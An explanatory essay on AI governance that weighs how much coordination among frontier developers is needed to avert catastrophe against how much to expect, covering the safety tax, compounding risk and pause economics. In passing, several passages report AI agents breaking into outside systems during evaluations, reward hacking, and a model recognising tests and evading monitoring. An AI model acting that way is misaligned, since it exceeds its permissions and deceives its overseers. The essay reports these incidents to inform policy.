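# How much coordination is needed to avert reckless AI development, and how much to expect

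## The two quantities and what they measure

A small number of companies, backed by a few states, build the most capable AI systems. Many of the people who run these projects say that such systems could cause a catastrophe. The cause might be a weapon built with AI's help, a war between rival powers, or a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. How likely this is depends partly on how careful the builders are, and how careful each one is depends on what it expects of the others. Researchers in AI governance therefore ask how much coordination among the builders would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and how much will probably happen.

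A person can have a firm view on how much coordination is needed and no view on how much to expect. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call international coordination essential to any strategy for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) without unacceptable risk. AGI here means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. The paper leaves the likelihood of enough coordination outside its scope.

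### Why developers take risks they would rather nobody took

The AI Safety Fundamentals team at BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, wrote a short synthesis of the usual explanations. It begins with the observation that a single developer with good intentions and a faulty system may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most decision makers choose well. This is why the number of developers matters. If, for illustration, ten developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one of them would make it would be about 18 per cent.

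Much of the temptation arises because a developer that releases a system early keeps the profits, while the added danger falls on everybody. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why the same problem does not ruin safety in the drug industry, where speed is also worth a great deal of money. They answer that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for safety failures, which limits how far the companies cut corners. They expect this limit to be weaker for AI, because buyers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, and regulators may do little better. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it gives too little weight to the very largest harms.

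Rivalry makes this worse if the first developer to deploy advanced AI takes most of the gains. A developer that expects to get nothing for coming second has little to lose by hurrying. The leader could calm its rivals by promising to share, but BlueDot Impact's team points out that it has no obvious way to make the promise believable. This argument depends on an advantage to being first, which may be weak or absent. In many markets, latecomers do better because they copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and her co-authors acknowledge this and present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

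Some developers will also misjudge the safety of their systems, because they don't understand well how those systems work. When developers estimate the same danger differently, the most optimistic one tends to deploy first, so its error usually matters more than the average error.

These pressures reinforce each other. A developer that expects a careless rival to deploy soon has a reason to cut corners itself, even if it fully understands the danger, because it may think its own system is the less dangerous of the two. The rival reasons the same way. Askell and her co-authors note that this race to the bottom could end with the winner releasing a system it considers worse than none at all, because it thinks the rival's would be worse still. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has indicated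 something similar, that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 saying that no company can slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

The strength of the downward pull is open to dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it is "very real", but he also describes a pull in the other direction. Recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. His evidence is Anthropic's own hiring experience, which makes the mechanism believable but gives little indication of how strong it is.

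### Need, expectation and shortfall

*Reckless development* means building or deploying AI with less care than it takes to keep the risk of catastrophe within a stated limit. Askell and her co-authors define its opposite, responsible development, as development whose risks are at levels most people would consider tolerable and whose risk estimates rest on acceptable evidence. A developer that skips its safety tests is therefore reckless even if the system it releases turns out to be harmless, because it had no good grounds for thinking the risk was low.

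*Coordination* means that developers or states restrain themselves on the understanding that others do too, whether through agreement, law, shared standards or tacit expectation. A company that would test its models thoroughly whatever its rivals did is showing restraint but not coordinating. Companies can coordinate and still compete. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research, describes developers cooperating by taking appropriate precautions while competing for customers.

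*Needed coordination* is the least coordination that keeps the risk of catastrophe below a stated level. *Expected coordination* is a forecast of how much coordination will occur, given as a probability for each possible amount. The *shortfall* is how far the coordination that occurs falls below what is needed.

A single forecast of expected coordination is not enough, because it can hide a large chance of falling short. Suppose coordination is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 is enough, and there is a 45 per cent chance that it reaches only 20 and a 55 per cent chance that it reaches 100. The average is 64, which is above the need. But there is still a 45 per cent chance of falling short by 40 points, and the surplus in the good case does nothing to help people in the bad one.

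These two quantities are easy to confuse with desirable and feasible coordination. *Desirable* coordination is whatever would be best, all things considered. It can exceed the need, since people may want a slower pace for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as jobs. It can also fall below the need, if restraint would do more harm than it prevents. BlueDot Impact's team notes the worry that very centralised control of AI could help an authoritarian regime entrench itself. *Feasible* coordination is whatever the parties could reach with effort. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but the two claims need separate arguments. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, separates them. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, he indicated at Davos in 2026 that he would back a pause if every company and country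 joined in. He was judging a pause desirable on a condition that may never be met.

How much coordination is feasible is also a different question from how much to expect. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on advanced AI development. The companies could perhaps have managed one, but "there was no pause", as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) write in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*.

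Regulation within one country is also distinct from coordination, though the two overlap. A national law can coordinate a country's developers by holding them all to the same restraint, but it does not bind their rivals abroad. Askell and her co-authors warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so strict rules in one country may lead governments to compete for the industry instead of making it safer. Regulation becomes coordination among states when each government adopts its rules on the understanding that others will adopt comparable ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, provided that someone attends to the gaps between jurisdictions.

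The distinction matters in practice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must settle the rules. A person could accept both statements, but a government that followed only OpenAI's advice, and only within its own borders, would leave the race between countries unchanged.

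### More of what?

"How much coordination" sounds like a question about one number. There are at least five.

Breadth concerns who takes part. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists AI labs, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities among the independent actors in AI development. Counting how many take part is a poor guide to breadth, because restraint by the four most careful developers out of five could do less good than restraint by the fifth. An essay in TIME describes a common worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may control the future.

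Depth is how much each participant gives up. In the shallowest arrangement that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, states do joint research on safety techniques. Deeper arrangements include mandatory tests and monitoring, and the deepest is an agreement not to build AGI at all. The safety tax partly measures depth. It is the extra time, money or computing power needed to build a system safely, or the performance lost by doing so.

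The value of a slowdown of a given duration depends on when it starts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. An event can also trigger the start, instead of a set date. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities halts certain work, other developers then halt theirs, and an investigation follows.

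The last dimension is the reliability of compliance, or how much of the promised restraint the participants deliver. It depends heavily on verification, which means checking that participants do what they promised. Amodei's proposal to have outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, primarily addresses this dimension.

In one imaginary case, five companies stop training new models for six months. In another, 150 states sign a declaration that imposes no duties.

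| Dimension | Five companies stop for six months | 150 states sign a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Five actors, though perhaps the whole frontier | Most of the world's states |
| Depth | Complete, for the work it covers | None |
| Duration | Six months | Open-ended |
| Starting date | The day training stops | The day of signature, when no conduct has to change |
| Reliability | Depends on whether anyone can check | Perfect and empty: nobody can break a duty that does not exist |

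Neither case is simply "more" coordination than the other. The declaration leads on breadth and duration, the stop on depth.

Multiplying the dimensions together still doesn't give a sound comparison. The stop would score thirty company-months, but so would thirty companies that stopped for one month each, and the two could have very different effects. The declaration would score zero, which may be too low, because a text without duties can give states a shared vocabulary and a place to meet, and they may add duties later. The stop could do more harm than good if a sixth, less careful company used the six months to take the lead.

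A common scale has to measure what people want coordination to achieve. The natural candidate is how much each arrangement lowers the probability of catastrophe compared with having no arrangement. This scale makes the two cases comparable in principle, but using it requires the estimates that are hardest to make.

### Needed for what?

The claim that the world "needs" a certain amount of coordination has no definite meaning until someone states how much risk they would tolerate. Suppose three people agree that the risk of catastrophe without any coordination is 10 per cent. The first would tolerate that risk and so needs no coordination. The second would tolerate 1 per cent and needs enough coordination to remove 90 per cent of the risk, while the third would tolerate 0.1 per cent and needs enough to remove 99 per cent of it.

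Let *c* be a package of coordination with a given breadth, depth, duration, starting date and reliability. Let *R(c)* be the probability of catastrophe under that package over a stated period, and let *r* be the tolerated risk. The package is enough if *R(c)* ≤ *r*, and the needed coordination is the smallest package that is enough. Because packages differ along five dimensions, there will usually be several smallest packages. For example, a short, deep halt and a long, mild slowdown might both be enough, so neither would be uniquely needed.

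Writers on the subject seldom give a value for *r*. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small". Askell and her co-authors appeal to what most people would tolerate, which is a reasonable definition but doesn't give a number.

They also differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight, and they count preventive war and the misuse of obedient AI as well as takeover by disobedient AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first to dominate everyone else. The second expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence and either die out or permanently lose its power. The third expects AI to replace a great deal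 of human labour without overturning the world order. Someone in the third camp may see little need for coordination to prevent extinction but a large need for help with unemployment.

Overall probabilities of an AI catastrophe already allow for the possibility that states will coordinate, so the risk without coordination is presumably higher, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out. Expert surveys produce figures of this kind. In one from 2023, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. If someone uses such a figure to estimate how much coordination is needed, the estimate will already include some expected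 coordination.

The word "needed" could refer to a necessary condition or a sufficient one. A condition is necessary if the risk stays too high without it, and sufficient if the risk is low enough once it holds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims that coordination among all relevant companies and governments is necessary to avoid extinction. BlueDot Impact's team suggests in a footnote that limits on competition are plausibly necessary for safe AI and also "nearly sufficient". They reason that developers without rivals would invest in safety to protect themselves, especially if some groundwork in safety research already existed.

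Limits on competition weaken the motive to hurry, but they don't directly prevent misjudgement, and a developer with no rivals can still believe that a dangerous system is safe. Coordination might therefore be necessary but not sufficient, if nobody learns how to build safe systems in the extra time it provides. Even where coordination would be sufficient, it might not be necessary, because safety might turn out to be cheap enough that every developer pays for it unprompted. Needed coordination is defined here as the smallest set of measures that would be sufficient given the state of safety research, so it changes as that research does.

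Neither quantity has an accepted measurement. Druzin and his co-authors find no scientific consensus even on the probability of the catastrophe, and researchers share no unit for measuring the coordination that might prevent it. Estimating how much coordination is needed starts with how difficult it is to make AI safe, and then requires settling who must take part and for how long. An estimate of how much to expect draws on the self-interest of developers and states, the history of earlier agreements and the events of 2026. The two estimates can then be put on a common scale.

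## How the difficulty of safety sets the coordination needed

If a safe AI system cost no more than an unsafe one and worked just as well, no developer would gain by building the unsafe one. The amount of coordination needed therefore depends heavily on the safety tax, which is the extra expense or lost performance that comes with making a system safe. *Alignment tax*, an online reference entry on the idea, credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with it. One is to reduce the tax, by finding cheaper safety techniques or favouring kinds of AI that are easier to make safe. The other is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them one at a time or by arranging for them to accept it together.

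When the tax is zero, the world needs no coordination for this purpose. When the tax is so high that making a system safe would make it useless, the risk stays low only if developers build no system at all. Between these extremes, the coordination needed depends on the gap between the tax that safety requires and the tax each developer would accept unprompted. If safety requires 30 per cent and developers would accept 10, coordination has to secure the other 20. A technical advance that cut the requirement to 10 per cent would also close the gap, so safety research can partly replace coordination.

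The researcher Rohin Shah noted that the "alignment tax" in Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), an overview of the field, covers only the extra work of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. He expected that coping with AI's wider effects would take extra work too. An obedient system can still help somebody build a weapon, so some reasons to coordinate would remain even if alignment took no extra work.

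### How the tax changes as AI improves

The safety tax may be low for one generation of AI and high for the next. In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed describing the tax as a function of capability.

He first asks how much safety any dangerous technology needs, at each level of capability, to avert the danger. For some problems, the requirement rises until somebody finds a solution and then stays flat. Error-correcting codes solved noisy signals this way, and fire-resistant materials work in buildings of any size. For other problems, such as computer security, the requirement keeps rising, because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Many real problems combine both patterns. Error-correcting codes still make every message a little less efficient, and individual software flaws often have clean fixes.

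Capability and safety have no natural units, so Cotton-Barratt measures both by what people invest in them, in dollars or researcher-months. The tax is then a ratio:

*T(C) = S(C) / C*

Here *C* is the total invested in capability so far, and *S(C)* is the total that must have been invested in safety by then. A 10 per cent tax means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability. A 100 per cent tax means equal spending, which is heavy but not prohibitive, and the tax can exceed 100 per cent.

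Cotton-Barratt expects the typical curve to start low, because a weak technology can do little harm, then rise to a peak and settle at a lower level. Around the peak, developers have to work out how to make the technology safe as well as apply what they learn. Once the research is complete, they only have to apply it. The curve could also have several peaks, or none above the long-run level if the safety research finishes early.

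Four features of the curve make coordination harder. Cotton-Barratt puts the height of the peak first, arguing that a tax that never exceeds 0.1 per cent should be fairly easy to pay, while one of a thousand times the capability spending would take very serious coordination. The height of the peak so largely determines how deep the coordination must be. A sudden peak leaves little time to negotiate, so the parties may need an agreement ready beforehand. A long peak requires them to maintain deep restraint for longer. Finally, a high long-run level requires an arrangement that lasts after the sense of emergency has passed, despite prolonged competitive pressure.

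A modest tax can feel much larger if it rises suddenly. Suppose developers have spent $100 billion on capability and $1 billion on safety, and the required tax jumps from 1 to 10 per cent while capability spending grows to $110 billion. Safety spending must then reach $11 billion, so half of the next $20 billion has to go to safety, even though the tax on total capability spending is only 10 per cent.

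### From a payment to a risk

Safety spending reduces risk without eliminating it, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a set of contours, like the height lines on a map. The 1 per cent contour shows the tax that holds the risk at 1 per cent for each level of capability. A reader can pick a tolerable risk and find the tax it requires, or start from the tax the world is likely to pay, given the coordination expected, and find the risk that remains.

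The figures in this table are invented. They give the chance of catastrophe at each stage of AI development if all developers bear the tax at the top of the column.

| Stage | 1% tax | 10% tax | 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early systems | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Peak | 40% | 15% | 2% |
| Mature systems | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| At least one catastrophe across the stages | 44% | 16% | 2.3% |

The bottom row combines the stages. For a 10 per cent tax, the combined figure is 1 − (0.995 × 0.85 × 0.99), or about 16 per cent.

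Suppose developers would accept a safety tax of 10 per cent without any coordination. Someone who tolerates a 20 per cent risk then needs no coordination, while someone who tolerates 5 per cent needs it only at the peak. Raising the tax to 100 per cent there, and keeping it at 10 per cent before and after, brings the total risk down to 3.5 per cent. An agreement that raised the tax to 100 per cent in the early and mature stages but left it at 10 per cent at the peak would achieve little, because the risk would still be about 15 per cent.

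The contours are close together when people understand a problem well and extra safety mostly means extra backups. They are far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, which Cotton-Barratt thinks may be true of AI. If so, the 15 per cent in the table may mostly reflect that uncertainty. There could be an 85 per cent chance that a 10 per cent tax is ample and a 15 per cent chance that it is nowhere near enough.

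Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, develops the same reading in more detail with an economic model. A company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator tries to minimise the danger, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how late new capabilities may arrive. If full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, shifting computing power from customers to safety early on cuts that risk to 51 per cent at the model's baseline budget. If it carries a 25 per cent risk, the shift cuts it to 14 per cent. The same budget thus leaves very different risks depending on how dangerous AI was to begin with, and both would be far too high for someone who tolerates 1 per cent. Among the rules Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowered the risk by no more than one further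 percentage point. That finding depends on how Gan calibrated the model, but it raises the possibility that developers could meet much of the tax without slowing down.

### Where the peak might come

Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people would have trouble building an independent power base or secretly running a leading AI laboratory, and companies that watched for AI attempts to steer them would have the advantage. Strongly superintelligent systems could do far more damage, but he expects that by the time they exist, researchers will have worked out, with AI's help, how to build minds that are safe by design and need little supervision. The systems in between could do great harm before researchers had finished working out how to make them safe.

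The required tax peaks higher if AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, because dangerous systems then arrive before the knowledge needed to control them, and lower if safety research speeds up more. Cotton-Barratt suspects that capabilities research will be easier to automate early, because a higher test score is easy to recognise, while telling which of two research directions is safer may take something like philosophical judgement. He grants that safety research could turn out to be the easier one to automate, and he is not very confident in the picture as a whole.

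Evidence from AI companies is mixed on whether safety work can keep pace with capabilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a small case in which it fell behind. By spring 2026, the company was producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model learns by earning rewards, faster than its systems could vet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) forecasts that models will soon do most security work, which would let the company's safeguards grow along with capability.

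Cotton-Barratt's argument is about existential risk from the AI systems themselves. If catastrophe includes misuse, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it, the peak could come earlier, because an obedient system might help its user cause a catastrophe well before any system was superintelligent.

### What safety costs developers now

The most direct measurements come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason made it less safe. Further training restored its safety but lowered its accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training it simply to refuse harmful requests restored more safety than training it on an alternative data set, but also lowered accuracy more. *Safety Tax* describes this trade-off as seemingly unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

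Later researchers have tried to avoid the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several approaches, including one that, during safety training, freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training. Its proposed method selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that a program can check, aiming to make the model safer without reducing its general ability.

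Some safety measures now need much less computing power. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, filters that block attempts to misuse its models, increased the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the figure for the new version at about 1 per cent. Monitoring a company's own models for unauthorised behaviour takes more. OpenAI estimates that it uses roughly 20 per cent of the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power to do the same work.

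Developers also lost time to safety and security problems in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. At Anthropic, engineers threw away three days of training in February after a model learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

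Developers also lose out when they hold back a finished model. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

The resources these safety measures use cannot be added up to a single percentage because they are measured in different units: two weeks of one kind of training, 150 engineers, and a fifth of the computing power in monitored workloads. Regular accounts of how companies divide their computing power would help. Anthropic has started to provide one, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on pace. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates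 what a much larger commitment might look like, with an example in which capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing power. None of the ongoing measures above comes near requiring a shift of that size.

The larger problem is that all these figures measure what developers chose to spend, not what safety required. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of the severe misalignment that later came to light, so the amount spent on them is a poor guide to what an adequate audit would cost. Better test results don't settle how much safety requires either. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with an earlier model to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. However, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor in tests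 of its ability to evade oversight. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that outside testers also found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have occurred because Astra recognised the test and behaved better.

Later systems could also take more resources to make safe, even as today's techniques take fewer. The misuse classifiers now need fewer resources because engineers improved their solution to a problem they already understood. Anthropic says that as models advance, it gets harder to monitor them and to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. The resources needed in 2026 are early points on Cotton-Barratt's curve, and we can't tell from them how high the peak will be.

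### Reserving costly safeguards for a few tasks

Even if strong safeguards stay expensive, developers might not need them everywhere. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) suggests using them only for the less than 1 per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If one action in a thousand costs a hundred times as much as usual, the total cost rises by only about 10 per cent. Companies already do something similar when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account and have everyone else send requests. If this works for AI, safety techniques that look too expensive could become practical, and developers would need much less coordination to pay for them.

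The total cost depends heavily on the share of work that counts as critical. If that share is 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the same safeguards almost double the total cost. The share must also be measured in computing power rather than tasks. Gooen's first example of critical work is developing and deploying frontier models, which can take up a large part of a company's computing power. His proposal would add less to the total cost if the costly agents handled only the most sensitive decisions within that work.

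Someone also has to identify the dangerous tasks correctly. A reader of *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* on the forum LessWrong asked whether the "top" tasks were top in risk or in the capability of the model. Gooen replied that he meant work where robustness matters most, such as handling a production database for a nuclear weapons programme. The importance of such tasks is obvious beforehand. If the sorting misses 5 per cent of the danger, even perfect safeguards on everything else remove only 95 per cent of it, which is too little if 99 per cent must be removed.

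The incidents of 2026 show how sorting can fail. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on large training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but the Hugging Face break-in came from an evaluation. Anthropic says its security effort in the spring also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. Both companies later extended their monitoring.

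OpenAI's new monitoring system nevertheless uses part of Gooen's idea. Lightweight detectors check every piece of text the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more intensive automated investigators. Only a few cases get the intensive check, but finding them requires the lighter check on everything. Gooen accepts that his plan would fail if the danger were spread widely across tasks, though he doubts it will be. His argument makes a low average tax plausible for dangers that people can locate in advance, but it is much weaker for systems that might disguise a dangerous action as a routine one.

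### The case that little coordination is needed

Little coordination may be needed if safety turns out to be cheap. The fall in classifier costs supports this possibility, and OpenAI describes Astra, its most capable released model as of September 2026, as its most aligned as well. If customers want systems that follow instructions and stay within their permissions, much safety work also improves the product. One objection is that safety has become cheap only for failures that developers can already recognise. Finding the failures that present tests miss may be the expensive part, and a low average cost would not help much if the amount of safety work needed rose suddenly.

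Customers will probably pay more for some kinds of safety than for others. Gooen expects that if companies offered more robust agents at a hundred times the price, customers would use them for some of their most important work. But a bank that will pay for an agent that doesn't corrupt its records has much less reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. Some safeguards also make the product worse for its buyers. For example, OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks can slow or stop legitimate work. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

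Fear may also lead developers to take precautions, since a large enough catastrophe would harm them too. OpenAI's pauses are consistent with this. But fear is enough only if developers judge the danger correctly, and they disagree about it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's view that its most capable models would not require one if it followed its safeguards, though Anthropic did suspend some of its riskier training. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in the autumn, said the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Developers must also believe that their own restraint would help. Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem" when it loosened its safety pledge, according to Engadget's *Anthropic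 weakens its safety pledge*.

The last argument comes from people who expect AI to advance like an ordinary technology, the third camp in Amadori and colleagues' survey of expert opinion. They expect capability to rise gradually, businesses to adopt it slowly, and failures to appear while still small enough to fix. The tax would then never have a high or sudden peak, and each country's regulators, courts and insurers could deal with most of the danger by themselves. The events of 2026 give this view some support, because the break-ins stopped far short of a catastrophe and the companies used them to repair weaknesses.

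The reply is that this kind of learning works only if repairs keep up with new dangers. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. AI also does a growing share of the work of building its successors, which could shorten the time available for each repair. If the ordinary-technology view is right, the share of effort that safety requires should level off as models improve, whereas if Cotton-Barratt is right, it should keep rising for several more model generations before it falls.

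## Who has to take part, and for how long

Safety work on advanced AI, however much is needed, protects people only if the right developers do it. One reckless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the others are careful.

The danger could come from many businesses as well as from a single developer. BlueDot Impact's team notes that humanity could lose power permanently if even a small share of businesses each deployed a somewhat capable system that pursued its own goals.

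### How risk adds up across developers

Suppose *n* developers each have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe over some period, and their failures are independent. The chance that one developer avoids catastrophe is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them do is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The total risk is what remains:

*Total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

| Developers | Total risk if each runs 5% | Risk each can run if the total is to stay at 10% |
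|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 1.0% |

A standard that is strict enough for two developers is about five times too lax for ten. Risk also accumulates over time. If each developer's 5 per cent risk is yearly, ten developers run a 64 per cent risk over two years, the same as twenty would in one. The dangerous period, as BlueDot Impact's team describes it, runs from when somebody learns to build powerful AI until somebody learns to build it safely, and more developers acquire the capability while it lasts. Mergers and joint research projects would reduce *n*, the number of developers.

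Real developers don't all run the same risk. If nine of them run 0.1 per cent each and the tenth runs 20 per cent, the combined risk is 20.7 per cent. Making the nine safe lowers it only to 20 per cent, while getting the tenth down to 1 per cent lowers it to 1.9 per cent. In such a case, an agreement that leaves out the most reckless developer barely reduces the combined risk, however many others sign.

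The formula overstates the risk if developers tend to fail together. Suppose all ten rely on the same safety technique, which has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw, and each developer has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. Each developer still runs a 5 per cent risk overall, but the total for all ten is just under 10 per cent instead of 40. Halving the number of developers would lower the total only to 9.7 per cent, while finding and fixing the flaw would remove the whole risk. Frontier developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so they probably share some errors, and to that extent joint safety research may do more good than keeping the number of developers small.

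Careful developers can also protect the world from careless ones. If their defences can contain four out of five dangerous failures, each developer's 5 per cent risk falls to 1 per cent, and the total risk for ten developers falls from 40 to just under 10 per cent. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, an essay whose author is married to Anthropic's president, bases much of its optimism on the hope that safe developers will team up until they outnumber the unsafe ones and can slow or stop them.

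The main objection is that attack may be easier than defence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, make this objection in their November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have better tools for a while. The *Playbook* essay grants that this is plausible but doesn't treat it as the most likely outcome. Still, a good average record of defence would be little comfort, because stopping every cyberattack would not reduce the risk of an engineered plague.

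### What a pause by the leaders buys

The follower lag is the time that developers behind the frontier need to match it. If the leaders stop and everyone else carries on at the same speed, the pause delays progress at the frontier by roughly the follower lag. Stopping earlier does not lengthen the delay. Suppose the leaders are three months short of a dangerous capability and their followers are four months behind them. If the leaders stop now, the followers reach the capability in seven months. The leaders would have reached it in three, so the pause delays it by four months.

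Most measurements of the lag compare closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months.

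The lag looks longer for hacking skills. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months. The two estimates roughly agree on the size of the lag, but they don't establish whether it is shrinking.

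These estimates could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be closer to eight months. However, testers often run open models through outside providers, which may degrade the models and exaggerate the gap. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, adds that the standard tests run each model in very simple software rather than the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

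When a single company stops, its nearest rival is usually another closed developer rather than an open-weight one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158.2 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 156.6 two months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 a week before GPT-5.5 came out. The margins of error overlap heavily. Judging by these scores, a pause by OpenAI alone would have gained very little time, although companies also have unreleased models that aren't included in these scores.

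MIRI's researchers expect a pause to gain more time if more countries join. If the United States paused alone, they expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

| Who stops | Who reaches the old frontier next | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| One leading US company | Another US company | Little or none |
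| All US developers | A Chinese developer | About 4 to 8 months |
| The United States and China | A developer in a third country | Perhaps two years |
| Everyone | Nobody, unless somebody cheats | As long as the agreement holds |

A pause can therefore last longer when more developers join it. If making the next generation of AI safe takes 12 months of work and the followers are 4 months behind, the leaders will have done a third of the work when the followers catch up. They can then resume development with eight months of safety work left, or stay paused and let less prepared developers pass them. To finish in time, the leaders could bring in more developers until the nearest outsider is at least a year behind. Otherwise, they would have to do the safety work three times as fast or slow the followers down.

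Several new developers may also catch up at once when the lag ends. BlueDot Impact notes that Huawei researchers matched the size of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 about a year after OpenAI announced it. Within roughly another half-year, about six developers had models that large. So a pause that outlasts the lag could end with a larger *n* than it began with.

### Would the followers keep their speed?

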